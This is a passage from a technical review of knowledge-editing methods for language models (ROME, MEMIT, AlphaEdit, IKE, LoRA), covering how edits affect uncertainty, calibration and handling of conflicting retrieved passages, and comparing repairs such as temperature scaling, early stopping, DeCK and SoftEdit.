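| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | IKE | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

Uncertainty grew in every case, by 12% to 86% for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Gu and colleagues attribute the growth to changing a model's weights, but that doesn't explain the result for IKE, which they list among the methods that update parameters although it only adds text to the prompt. IKE increased uncertainty on Llama 3 about as much as the other methods did. Perhaps any new fact that conflicts with what a model learned in training makes its answers less stable, whether the fact is added through the weights or the prompt.

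The scores also don't all measure the same thing, because for Llama 2 on the two WikiData sets, the paraphrases weren't about the edited fact. In the published example, the edit is about the siblings of a man called Basil Hamilton, but the test question is who plays Basil Hamilton in the television series *The Americans*, a supposed fact that the model itself had supplied. MEMIT's 0.86 comes from this version of the test, so it belongs with the evidence that edits affect answers to other questions about the same subject.

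The prompt for Llama 3 included an instruction to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. If a model says this every time, its answers have almost no variation. If an edit then leads it to give the new answer four times out of five, $\Delta U$ rises even though the edit mostly worked.

The two kinds of variation are also hard to separate, because with only five answers per paraphrase, the averages differ by chance. Even if rewording had no effect, $U_{\text{across}}$ would be roughly 70% of $U_{\text{within}}$.

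### Human ratings and answers that start well

Gu and colleagues checked whether $\Delta U$ reflects worse answers by comparing it with human ratings on 20 questions and related questions about neighbouring facts. Two experts scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 5 for an essentially correct answer. The table shows their average scores across the edited and neighbouring questions.

| Method | $\Delta U$ | Rating before | Rating after | Drop |
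|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaEdit | 0.35 | 3.75 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| MEMIT | 0.43 | 3.77 | 3.08 | 0.68 |
| ROME | 0.54 | 2.78 | 2.18 | 0.60 |

The final ratings follow the order that $\Delta U$ would predict, but the absolute drops don't, because MEMIT's was the largest. As a share of the starting score, the drops do follow that order, at 12%, 18% and 22%. However, three methods would match a given order by chance one time in six. ROME's low rating before editing is also odd, because the first ratings should have been about equal if all three methods started from the same model.

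The comparison shows a type of failure that the rating scale was meant to catch, in which the first token of an answer is right and the rest is wrong. Two edits that counted as complete successes failed this way. One AlphaEdit edit set the answer to whether Thompson had ever changed teams to "Yes". The edited model began "Yes, that's correct" and then wrote that Thompson had spent an entire career with the Warriors. A MEMIT edit made David Cameron the current British prime minister. The edited model's answer began with Cameron's name but then said he held the office from 2010 to 2016.

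### Why more variation isn't miscalibration

Uncertainty can grow while calibration improves, and Gu and colleagues didn't compare uncertainty with accuracy. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *SPUQ*, which introduced the method Gu and colleagues adapted. They turned agreement between answers to different versions of a prompt into a confidence score from 0 to 1.

In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It gave the wrong answer, "No", a probability of 92%. Two of four paraphrases led to "Yes", so the new confidence score was 50%. Paraphrasing exposed a mistake that repeated sampling of the original question would probably have missed. Across five models and several datasets, Gao and colleagues reduced ECE by about half on average.

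The same reasoning applies to an edited model. Suppose that before an edit, a model gives the same answer to every version of a question, and those answers are right 60% of the time. If its answers agree only 60% of the time after the edit and accuracy stays at 60%, $\Delta U$ has gone up and the model is better calibrated. If accuracy has risen to 95% while agreement is still 60%, the model is underconfident.

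The growth in uncertainty is compatible with the underconfidence that Hasegawa and colleagues measured on rephrased prompts, since an edit that carries over weakly to new wordings would produce both. But the growth in uncertainty is also compatible with accuracy falling as fast as confidence.

### How an edit disturbs other facts

Gu and colleagues explain the instability with an argument about least-squares edits, the kind of weight change that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit make. A single edit adds a matrix $\Delta W = u r^{\top}$ to a layer's weights. The vector $r$ determines which inputs the edit responds to, and $u$ is the direction in which it moves the output. If another question produces the key $k$, the layer's output for that question changes by

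$$\Delta W k = u\,(r^{\top} k)$$

This is zero only if $k$ is perpendicular to $r$. After the DiCaprio edit, any overlap between $r$ and Kate Winslet's key pushes the layer's output for Winslet in the direction meant to produce "Syria". The researchers put the size of such a push at about 2.5 to 3.5 for one ROME edit. A typical internal vector in the model has a length of about 64, so the push will often be too small to change an answer. With MEMIT, however, the vectors that make up each new edit grew longer as edits accumulated.

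Their conclusion that the interference is unavoidable is too strong. An edit can leave the outputs for any chosen set of keys unchanged, provided DiCaprio's key isn't a linear combination of them. Setting $r$ to the part of DiCaprio's key that is perpendicular to all the others makes $r^{\top}k$ zero for each one. The obstacle is that keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 dimensions, and the model has to store far more associations than that.

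In one experiment, the researchers added a penalty to ROME to protect five entities. When they gave the penalty enough weight, ROME failed to finish within 1,000 steps. Since five keys are easy to protect in principle, the failure looks like a problem with that penalty rather than proof that protection can't work.

Their check of AlphaEdit is more telling. AlphaEdit is supposed to block changes that would affect stored facts, but its projection left between 14,293 and 14,326 of the 14,336 directions open, so it blocked 43 at most. (An appendix also reads these figures the other way round, as leaving AlphaEdit almost no room to edit. That is hard to square with its edit success of 96.6% in the same paper.)

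The disturbance builds up more in some least-squares editors than in others. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tracked how far a layer's outputs for a sample of preserved keys moved during 10,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. The outputs moved least with a version of MEMIT that gives the same result as making all the edits in one batch. The disturbance kept growing with the other methods, at different rates.

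Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, found evidence that edits change the probabilities of neighbouring facts. They took questions with several correct answers, such as which countries have hosted the Winter Olympics, and used edits to add one more. When they added invented answers to Llama 2 7B with ROME, locality was 94.4%, yet their score for forgetting the other correct answers was 93%, and their score for letting in related wrong answers was 82%. Some of the forgetting is arithmetic, because an edit that gives one answer a probability of 95% leaves only 5% for the rest. But this can't explain why related wrong answers gained probability while correct ones lost it.

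Editing can also affect the model's answers to unrelated questions. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, by a different team also cited as Gu and colleagues, measured how much editing changed the log probability of Llama 3 8B Instruct's original answers to such questions. The average change was 6.32 with AlphaEdit and 2.46 with UltraEdit. If these are natural logarithms, the AlphaEdit figure means that probabilities changed by a factor of more than 500. Accuracy on those questions, as marked by another model, fell only from 44.4% to 42.1% with AlphaEdit.

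*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* proposes scoring locality by how much an edit changes the model's predictions. One score is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, and another is the share of the most probable tokens that stay the same. These scores would detect a change in probabilities even when the answer stays the same, but they can't show whether the model's confidence became a better or worse guide to its accuracy.

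### Unedited facts and conflicting passages

Anand's *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* comes closer to answering that question. It concerns systems that search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the model has to choose between them. Anand tested whether 1,000 edits would change how the model makes that choice for unedited facts.

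The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and edits from CounterFact. The test facts shared no subject with the edits. Of 500 candidate facts, Anand kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently with three prompt templates.

Each fact came with four passages. One agreed with the model's remembered answer. The other three asserted the same alternative answer, one as a genuine update, one as a plain false claim, and one with an unsupported appeal to authority. Because those three differ only in framing, a model can tell good evidence from bad only by the framing.

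Suppose the question is about Kate Winslet's citizenship, the remembered answer $y_{\text{mem}}$ is "British" and the alternative $y_{\text{alt}}$ is "Canadian". For a question $q$ and passage $c$, Anand computes the log odds between the two answers:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c)$$

If "Canadian" has probability 0.6 and "British" 0.2, then $M = \log 3$, or about 1.1. Anand reverses the sign for the passage that agrees with the model's memory. The resulting score, $A$, is positive when the model favours the passage and negative when it favours a different answer. The absolute value of $A$ shows how strongly the model favours that answer.

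The average of $A$ was a poor summary. In a pilot test with false claims, the average change after editing was −2.70 but the median was −6.06, because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The clearer effect was that the standard deviation of the scores fell from 12.08 to 5.56, which meant the model had become less able to distinguish one case from another.

Bunching is harmless if the firmest decisions are still the most accurate. To check this, Anand ranked the decisions by the size of $A$ and computed AURC, the average error rate as a system accepts more decisions, starting with the firmest.

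| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of $A$, relative to no edit | Rise in AURC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Careful LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

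LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. Anand chose the settings for the careful version using only edit success and locality. After 1,000 edits, the edited model had exactly the same MMLU score as the unedited model, but its AURC had risen about twenty times as much as it did with random changes of the same size in the same layers.

Most of the increase in errors was in the quarter of decisions with the highest confidence, which a system would be most likely to rely on. The error rate in that quarter rose from 0.217 to 0.342, about three times the rise in the overall error rate.

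AURC rose by nearly the same amount in both models, even though their reliance on the passages changed in opposite directions. The model with careful LoRA edits relied on the passages less, with a median shift of 8.47 away from them, while the MEMIT model relied on them slightly more, with a shift of 1.69 towards them.

### Whether general damage explains the result

A small loss of ability could go unnoticed despite the identical MMLU scores. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 0.0025, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. The margin of error on such a sample is nearly five percentage points either way.

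Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, did show damage from careful LoRA, almost tripling from 9.80 to 28.96. Anand also added random noise at five levels of severity. At the most severe level, perplexity was 25.97 and AURC rose by 0.088, close to the 0.107 for careful LoRA. Anand points out that this much noise also cut MMLU to 0.3725, whereas LoRA did not lower it. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how much of the LoRA result comes from whatever raised the perplexity.

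MEMIT is the clearer case because it raised perplexity only to 11.49. Anand compared it with noise that did slightly more damage on both general measures (an MMLU score of 0.565 and a perplexity of 12.44). MEMIT still reduced the spread of $A$ on false claims much further than the noise did, with a difference in the spread ratio of 0.366 (95% interval 0.276 to 0.452).

Another control trained each edit towards the answer to a different fact. After 100 edits with aggressive LoRA, these scrambled edits reduced the spread as much as the real ones did, so Anand treats that result as a side effect of fine-tuning and leaves it out of the main findings. Careful LoRA may have the same problem to a lesser degree, but the listed checkpoints include no scrambled version of it. At 1,000 edits, the scrambled versions damaged the model too badly to be a useful comparison.

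MEMIT's effect was also distributed across the five layers it changes. Applying its change to any single layer barely altered the spread of $A$, and undoing the change in any single layer recovered only about half of the loss. A developer therefore couldn't repair the model by restoring one layer.

### From the controlled test to retrieval

Choosing between two fixed answers is artificial, so Anand also had the models answer freely from retrieved documents. The collection contained one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each fact, plus 600 irrelevant ones. Anand ran the search once and gave every version of the model the same three passages for each question.

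The unedited model got 59.2% of the questions right. After 1,000 edits, accuracy was 47.1% with careful LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. On most questions, the edited models followed one of the bad documents.

These losses are probably larger than an ordinary system would suffer, because every question retrieved all three competing documents, whereas most real searches would return passages that largely agree. The test was hard even for the unedited model, which scored only 59.2% on facts it had known with confidence.

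The rise in AURC correctly ranked five edited versions of the model by their accuracy in the retrieval test, but it was much less useful for predicting which facts would fail. For careful LoRA, the edited model's score $A$ predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.523 for the unedited model's confidence. For MEMIT, $A$ had an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than chance and worse than the unedited model's 0.603. An operator could use the test to reject a badly edited model, but not to decide which of its answers to distrust.

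Careful LoRA also raised AURC in other settings, though by varying amounts. On rephrased questions, the rise was 0.135, compared with 0.001 for matched noise. On 66 zsRE facts, it was 0.074. On Mistral 7B Instruct, it was 0.090, 0.149 or 0.047, depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. All three are more than ten times the largest rise from noise, so careful LoRA does seem to raise AURC on this model, but Anand declines to give an average size.

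With their published settings, AlphaEdit on Qwen and MEMIT on Mistral left the model scoring at chance on MMLU, a test of general ability, as did aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Edit success was still 100%, and locality looked normal. AlphaEdit's failure depended on edit order and batch size, since another order of the same edits gave an MMLU score of 0.5175 and larger batches gave 0.5750. Anand also used 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate which keys AlphaEdit and MEMIT should preserve, which may have worsened their failures. Anyone making many edits should run a general ability test as well as measuring the usual three scores.

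### Why rescaling can't restore a lost ranking

A developer could rescale a model's scores to correct its confidence if editing only made it too high or too low by a consistent amount, but Anand found a different kind of fault. Suppose a model makes four decisions, and editing changes how firmly it makes them. The last column shows the scores after editing, doubled to bring their average back to 7.

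| Decision | Outcome | Score before editing | Score after editing | After rescaling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Right | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| B | Right | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C | Wrong | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| D | Right | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Before editing, a system could accept the three most confident decisions without an error. After editing, the wrong decision ranks second, so accepting even the top two includes an error. The edit raises AURC from 0.06 to 0.27, and the correction leaves it there because doubling every score does not change the ranking.

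The same is true of any correction that keeps the scores in the same order. To move decision C back to the bottom, a correction would need further information that distinguishes C from the other decisions. Knowing which facts had been edited wouldn't help, because Anand tested only unedited facts.

With careful LoRA, ECE on MMLU hardly changed, from 0.296 to 0.299. With aggressive LoRA, it improved to 0.266, although AURC rose by 0.124. The two scores come from different questions, so ECE on MMLU doesn't show that the decisions about passages were well calibrated. A developer who checked only ECE on a general test would have had no warning of the rise in AURC.

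## Reducing the gap

A developer who finds a gap between confidence and accuracy can rescale the edited model's probabilities, edit the model differently, or change how it generates answers. Rescaling takes the least computation, and methods that do extra work for every question take the most. Researchers have measured how these methods affect accuracy and the probability of the edit target, but apparently nobody has tested whether any of them closes the gap in a model with ordinary factual edits.

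### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every token's score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it. With two possible answers, $T = 0.5$ turns a confidence of 0.75 into 0.90. Changing the temperature doesn't change which token is most probable, so accuracy stays the same if the software always picks that token.

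To choose $T$, a tester collects questions with known answers and picks the value with the lowest calibration error on them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude. The best value was 3.3, which reduces a confidence of 0.99 to 0.80. The method doesn't change the weights, and it needs little labelled data because it fits only one number.

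As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out, people more often set a language model's temperature by hand to control how varied its text is. A developer can separate the two uses by applying the fitted temperature only to the reported confidence. Applying it to sampling as well could help an underconfident model reason. For example, if "Syria" has probability 0.80, "America" 0.12 and "Canada" 0.08, a temperature of 0.5 raises "Syria" to 0.97. Top-p sampling with $P = 0.9$ would then never draw "America".

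Hasegawa and colleagues leave temperature scaling to future work, and there seems to be no published test of it on a conventionally edited model. Anand lists a related control, in which the unedited model's temperature is set so that its level of confidence matches the edited model's, but the paper's tables contain no result for it.

Temperature scaling would probably help with rephrased questions about edited facts, because several edited models were underconfident at nearly every level of confidence. But one temperature can't correct opposite errors. For example, a model might have a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.80 on rephrased questions about edited facts, but a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60 on other questions about the same subjects, where it sometimes wrongly answers with the edit target.

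| Temperature | Confidence, rephrased questions (accuracy 0.80) | Confidence, other questions (accuracy 0.60) | Average gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 3.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

A temperature of 0.29 calibrates the model's confidence on the rephrased questions but pushes its confidence on the others close to 100%. The best single temperature, 3.42, makes the underconfident answers even more underconfident. At every temperature, confidence remains higher for the less accurate answers.

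Separate temperatures would solve this if the software could distinguish the two kinds of question. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of models' answers to altered French inputs, fits a temperature on 840 unaltered inputs and applies it unchanged to the altered ones. It also fits a separate temperature for each degree of alteration. This design would suit edited models, with one temperature fitted on original prompts and another on rephrased ones. Fitting on the original prompts alone would work poorly, because most models are close to calibrated on them after editing with ROME or IKE.

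Even a separate temperature for every question has limits, because it can only sharpen or flatten the probabilities the model already assigns. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measured how well models' outputs fit a target distribution. It gave the original models an unrealistic advantage by using whichever temperature turned out best for each prompt, but they still fitted the target less well than both fine-tuned versions in ten of twelve cases.

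### Stopping the edit earlier

ROME and related methods use gradient descent to find an internal vector that makes the edit target probable. Gupta and colleagues stop this search as soon as the target is the most probable token after the edit's prompt for every random passage placed before the prompt. Stopping early cuts the time per edit with EMMET on Llama 3 8B from 7.65 to 1.86 seconds.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The probabilities come from edits made one at a time, and the paraphrase scores come from a model with 10,000 accumulated edits.

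| Method | Probability of edit target | With early stopping | Paraphrase score | With early stopping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EMMET | 0.99 | 0.61 | 75.06 | 86.12 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.41 | 49.29 | 57.58 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.75 | 0.33 | 63.44 | 82.08 |

Gupta and colleagues explain that weaker edits do better on rephrased questions because edits that are too strong make the model forget facts from earlier edits. The gain may therefore be much smaller with only a few edits. CounterFact's paraphrase score also overstates accuracy.

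None of their measures compares confidence with accuracy, and early stopping could easily make underconfidence worse. EMMET's weight change reproduces the chosen vector exactly, so right after an edit the target should rank first on the original prompt almost every time. With early stopping, the model would be right nearly 100% of the time but only 61% confident, a gap of almost 39 points, compared with about one point without early stopping.

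Confidence on rephrased questions would probably be lower too. Suppose rewording a question cuts the target answer's log-odds by two-thirds. A target that starts at 0.99 drops to 0.82, while one that starts at 0.61 drops to 0.54. Both still rank first, so accuracy is the same, but confidence is 28 points lower in the second case. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, early stopping leaves edited facts less probable than the facts the model learned in pretraining, whose probability averaged 0.49. Some of those edits may have failed, in which case low confidence would be appropriate.

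Early stopping makes more sense as a remedy for overconfidence, because a weaker edit should interfere less with answers to other questions about the same subject. Gupta and colleagues didn't test that directly, however.

*Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* applies a similar idea to each token separately, in a method called OVERTONE. Instead of pushing every token of the new answer towards probability 1, OVERTONE trains token $i$ towards a mixture:

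$$\pi_{\text{target}} = \lambda\,\delta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{model}}$$

Here $\delta_i$ gives the correct token probability 1, $\pi_{\text{model}}$ is the model's current prediction without its least likely tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. If the correct token wouldn't rank first in the mixture, OVERTONE uses $\delta_i$ alone. Training on a token stops once the model's prediction is within a set distance of the target.

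OVERTONE recomputes the mixture from the model's own predictions, so the target keeps moving towards certainty as the model learns, rather than settling at a fixed level of confidence. The stopping distance determines how confident the model becomes, and a developer could in principle tune that distance on rephrased questions. OVERTONE is meant to improve reasoning from new facts, so any benefit for calibration would be a side effect.

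### Teaching the model to use the fact

Both kinds of early stopping weaken the link between a prompt and the edit target. Zhang and colleagues try to change what the model learns from the edit, so that a model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft doesn't answer "Steve Jobs" to every question about Microsoft. Their method, Learn the Inference, uses the unedited model as a teacher. They put the new fact in that model's prompt with a question, record how it processes the question, and train the edited model to process it the same way.

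In ROME, this means adding two terms to the loss in the search for the internal vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new fact}}$$

The subject term compares the two models' internal representations of "Microsoft" at a layer after the edited one. The output term compares their predictions for the next token. The remaining term is the usual one that makes the edit target probable. The weights $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ balance the three terms.

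The method greatly reduced wrong uses of the edit target in GPT-J:

| | ROME | ROME with Learn the Inference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multi-step questions: probability of the edit target (wrong) | 41.03% | 11.12% |
| Multi-step questions: probability of the right answer | 17.96% | 17.17% |
| Same subject, different relation: probability of the edit target (wrong) | 54.15% | 10.18% |
| Same subject, different relation: probability of the right answer | 1.80% | 3.52% |
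| Rephrased questions: new answer beats old one | 99.27% | 96.27% |

Most of the probability taken from the wrong answer didn't go to the right one. On multi-step questions, the right answer's probability fell slightly. On other questions about the same subject, it rose, but it had been 6.95% before any editing. However, the right answer was more probable than the edit target on 69.8% of multi-step questions, up from 34.9%.

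Zhang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but judging by their figures, the worst overconfidence may be gone. With plain ROME, the edit target's probability on other questions about the same subject implied a gap of at least 47 points between confidence and accuracy. It no longer does, because the target's probability now averages only 10%, and the right answer is more probable than the target on 28% of the questions. The model could still be overconfident in some other wrong answer.

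Edited models may well remain underconfident on rephrased questions, because the edit imitates a model that has the new fact in its prompt. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, left most models underconfident when Hasegawa and colleagues reworded the question.

Without the output term, the method performed about as badly as plain ROME. A simpler alternative is to train on other facts about the same subject during the edit, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters. This improved MEMIT's results on all four tests for intrusion by the edit target. With ROME, Learn the Inference did better on all four tests than training on these extra facts, and it doesn't require anyone to write them.

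### Contrasting answers with and without the new fact

When the new fact is in the prompt rather than the weights, a model may still answer with what it learned in training. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this stubborn knowledge. In one example, the prompt for Llama 2 7B Chat includes the statement that the official language of France is English. The score for "English" rises from 12.2 to 17.1, but "French" still scores higher, at 17.6.

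Their method, DeCK, makes use of how much the new fact changed each score. At every step, the model predicts the next token once with the new fact in the prompt and once without it. If $P_E$ and $P_B$ are the two predictions, each token $x$ gets the new score

$$F(x) = \log P_E(x) - \gamma \log P_B(x)$$

Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. The setting $\gamma$, which is 0.2 in the main experiments, controls how heavily DeCK penalises the old prediction. DeCK rules out any token with less than 1% of the top token's probability in $P_E$, since the subtraction could otherwise promote nonsensical tokens. Before the comparison, it boosts tokens that resemble the new fact.

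In the example, "French" scores 0.516 higher than "English" with the new fact and 7.055 higher without it. The contrast changes the difference to 0.516 − 0.2 × 7.055, or about −0.9, so "English" now scores higher. Without the extra boost, "English" rises from 37% to 71% of the two words' combined probability.

Bi and colleagues tested DeCK on the multi-step questions of MQuAKE-3K, giving the model only the edited facts relevant to each question. DeCK raised IKE's accuracy from 31.6% to 54.7% on Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 34.1% to 46.7% on Mistral 7B Instruct. The gains were much smaller when the software had to find the relevant facts among all the edits. On Llama 2 7B Chat, IKE's accuracy rose only from 20.7% to 22.4%. MeLLo, a method that breaks a question into steps and looks up edits for each one, gained more, rising from 32.6% to 43.1%.

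DeCK is also sensitive to $\gamma$. On Llama 2 13B Chat, IKE alone scored 63.8%. Adding DeCK raised this to 84.6% with $\gamma = 0.2$ but lowered it to 48.5% with $\gamma = 0.5$. Because the model has to process two prompts, answers take about 1.6 times as long.

The paper's subtitle refers to "Enhancing Large Language Model Confidence on Edited Facts", and its plots show the new facts gaining probability. But higher confidence improves calibration only if the model was underconfident, and Bi and colleagues didn't compare confidence with accuracy. Their method could reduce IKE's underconfidence on rephrased questions, but it could also make the model overconfident, since the formula doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

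DeCK has the opposite effect on questions unrelated to the new fact, where it lowers the model's confidence. If adding the fact leaves the prediction unchanged, $P_E$ equals $P_B$ and the score becomes $(1-\gamma)\log P_B(x)$. This is temperature scaling with $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 1.25 when $\gamma$ is 0.2. With two possible answers, a confidence of 0.95 would drop to 0.91. So a model that was well calibrated on unedited facts would become slightly underconfident about them, unless the software applies DeCK only to questions that need it.

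### Editing towards several answers

Qiu and colleagues' SoftEdit is the only repair here that trains a model to give an answer a chosen probability. It is for questions with several acceptable answers. For example, when people were asked to name something that is hard to do while driving in snow, one of the test questions, their answers split 51% to 49% between "stop" and "turn". SoftEdit trains the model to give these answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49.

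It changes only the model's final layer, which turns the internal state into token scores, and only the rows for tokens that appear in the accepted answers. Gradient descent finds the change that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{gen}}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}\bigr)$$

- The alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, pulls the probability of each answer's first token towards the share of people who gave that answer. It also makes the rest of the answer nearly certain once the model has written the first token, so the probability of the whole answer is close to the same share.
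- The generalization loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$, is meant to preserve the split when someone rewords the question. It penalises the model if a small change in its internal state would affect the probabilities of two popular answers differently.
- The locality loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$, keeps the split from spreading to similar questions with one clear answer. It trains on prompts that state one of the answers before asking the question, and the model has to give that answer a probability of 1.

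SoftEdit stores each weight change with a vector that represents the question. When a new question arrives, the software finds the nearest stored question and rejects the match if the distance is too large. Otherwise, a small language model checks whether the two questions are paraphrases. If they are, the software adds the stored change to the weights for that one answer. The check takes about 16 milliseconds.

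Qiu and colleagues tested SoftEdit on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 8,326 common-sense questions that the model got wrong before editing. The first three columns of results show how closely the model's probabilities match the target shares, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that is certain of one answer when people are evenly split between two would score 0.44.

| Method | Edited question | Rephrased question | Similar question with one clear answer | Unrelated answers unchanged |
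|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on the most popular answer | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on the shares | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| GRACE, trained on the shares | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| SoftEdit | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

Much of the improvement on the edited question comes from the choice of target, since fine-tuning alone rose from 0.48 to 0.81 when it used the shares as targets. SoftEdit's own contribution is clearer on rephrased questions, though its score of 0.72 still leaves considerable error. SoftEdit also changed about a quarter of the answers that the model had originally got right on unrelated questions.

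### Why rescaling failed in that test

Qiu and colleagues also tried to recalibrate the unedited model on the same questions. The model scored 0.04 without recalibration and 0.02 with each of three methods: a single temperature, a separate temperature fitted for each question, and a small module trained to choose temperatures from the model's internal state. They conclude that global recalibration fails because different questions need different corrections, and because changing the temperature can't move a wrong answer below a right one.

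This result shows that rescaling can't replace an edit, but not whether rescaling helps after a successful one. The test contained only questions the unedited model had got wrong, so the model's top answer was nearly always outside the accepted set, and changing the temperature doesn't change which answer ranks first. After a successful edit, the right answer already ranks first and only its probability is off, which changing the temperature can correct.

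### Matching people is different from being right

SoftEdit's target also differs from reliability. It is designed to give an answer a probability of 0.70 if 70% of people chose it, whether or not it is correct. Qiu and colleagues describe both goals as matching probabilities to observed frequencies, but their goal applies to a single question, while reliability applies to a group of questions.

The two goals agree if "correct" means matching the reply of a randomly chosen person, but otherwise they can conflict. Suppose 70% of people say Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.70 matches those people perfectly, but its answer is wrong and it is overconfident by 70 points. In the snow example, the paper's accuracy score counts both "stop" and "turn" as correct, so a model that answers "stop" with 51% confidence would be scored as right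 and look underconfident by 49 points.

The ECE that the paper reports for SoftEdit compares a quick estimate of each answer's probability with how often the model gave that answer in 100 samples, so it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy.

For a fact with one right answer, SoftEdit's target is a probability of 1, so it offers no advantage over ordinary editing in this respect. But if a source of new facts is right 95% of the time, a developer could use SoftEdit to give each new answer a target of 0.95 and leave 0.05 for the old one. A model that matched those targets would be as confident in the new facts as the source is accurate, even if nobody knew which facts were wrong. No one seems to have tried this.

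### Matching the repair to the fault

| What the tests show | Repair to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to rephrased questions are right but confidence is too low | A temperature below 1 for questions about edited facts | The software has to recognise those questions |
| The edit target appears in answers to other questions about the subject | Learn the Inference, or extra training on other facts about the subject | Slightly less success on rephrased questions |
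| Later edits make the model forget earlier ones | Early stopping | Probably more underconfidence |
| The new fact is in the prompt but the old answer wins | DeCK | Slower answers, and lower confidence on unrelated questions |
| The question has several acceptable answers | SoftEdit | Needs data on how people answer, and changes some unrelated answers |
| Wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones | A different measure of confidence, or a different edit | Extra computation, or starting again |

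A developer who combines repairs should fit the temperature last, because the other repairs change the probabilities it corrects. The last row covers the damage that Anand found on unedited facts, where rescaling does not fix the faulty order. An alternative measure, the average over several wordings, did well in the tests by Kissling and colleagues but needs several prompts for each question.

### When to use retrieval instead

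A developer can also leave the model unedited, keep new facts in a database and add the relevant ones to the prompt. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared this approach, called retrieval, with editing on a large stream of real updates. Retrieval was far more accurate but took more computation per question. With equal computation, ordinary continued fine-tuning beat the specialised editing methods.

The best editing methods can now make far more edits without harming a model's general abilities. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that the methods then available preserved those abilities for only a few dozen edits. Gupta and colleagues combined early stopping with a limit on the growth of the edited weights, and made 10,000 edits without loss on their tests of general ability.

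The argument for editing is mostly about engineering. *K-Edit* (2025) notes that changing the weights leaves the model's architecture and code unchanged, whereas a retrieval system such as MeLLo needs a database and several model calls for each question. Editing therefore suits a small number of stable facts in a model that must answer quickly or run without a database.

How well retrieval works depends on how many facts are added to the prompt. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), which argues for retrieval over editing, found that adding more facts improved performance on rephrased questions but worsened it on questions that build on the new fact. With Llama 3.1, five facts worked best on WikiData-counterfact and three on zsRE.

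Retrieval does not guarantee good calibration either. IKE, for example, is underconfident on rephrased questions. But this error is easier to handle with retrieval, because the software can track when it adds a new fact and apply a separate temperature or threshold to those answers. An operator can also check the fact against its source.

Retrieval needs particular care with a heavily edited model, because the edits in Anand's test made models worse at choosing between conflicting documents. The shop that changed its return period would do better to leave the model unedited and retrieve the current policy, because the policy will change again and replacing a document is easier than undoing an edit.
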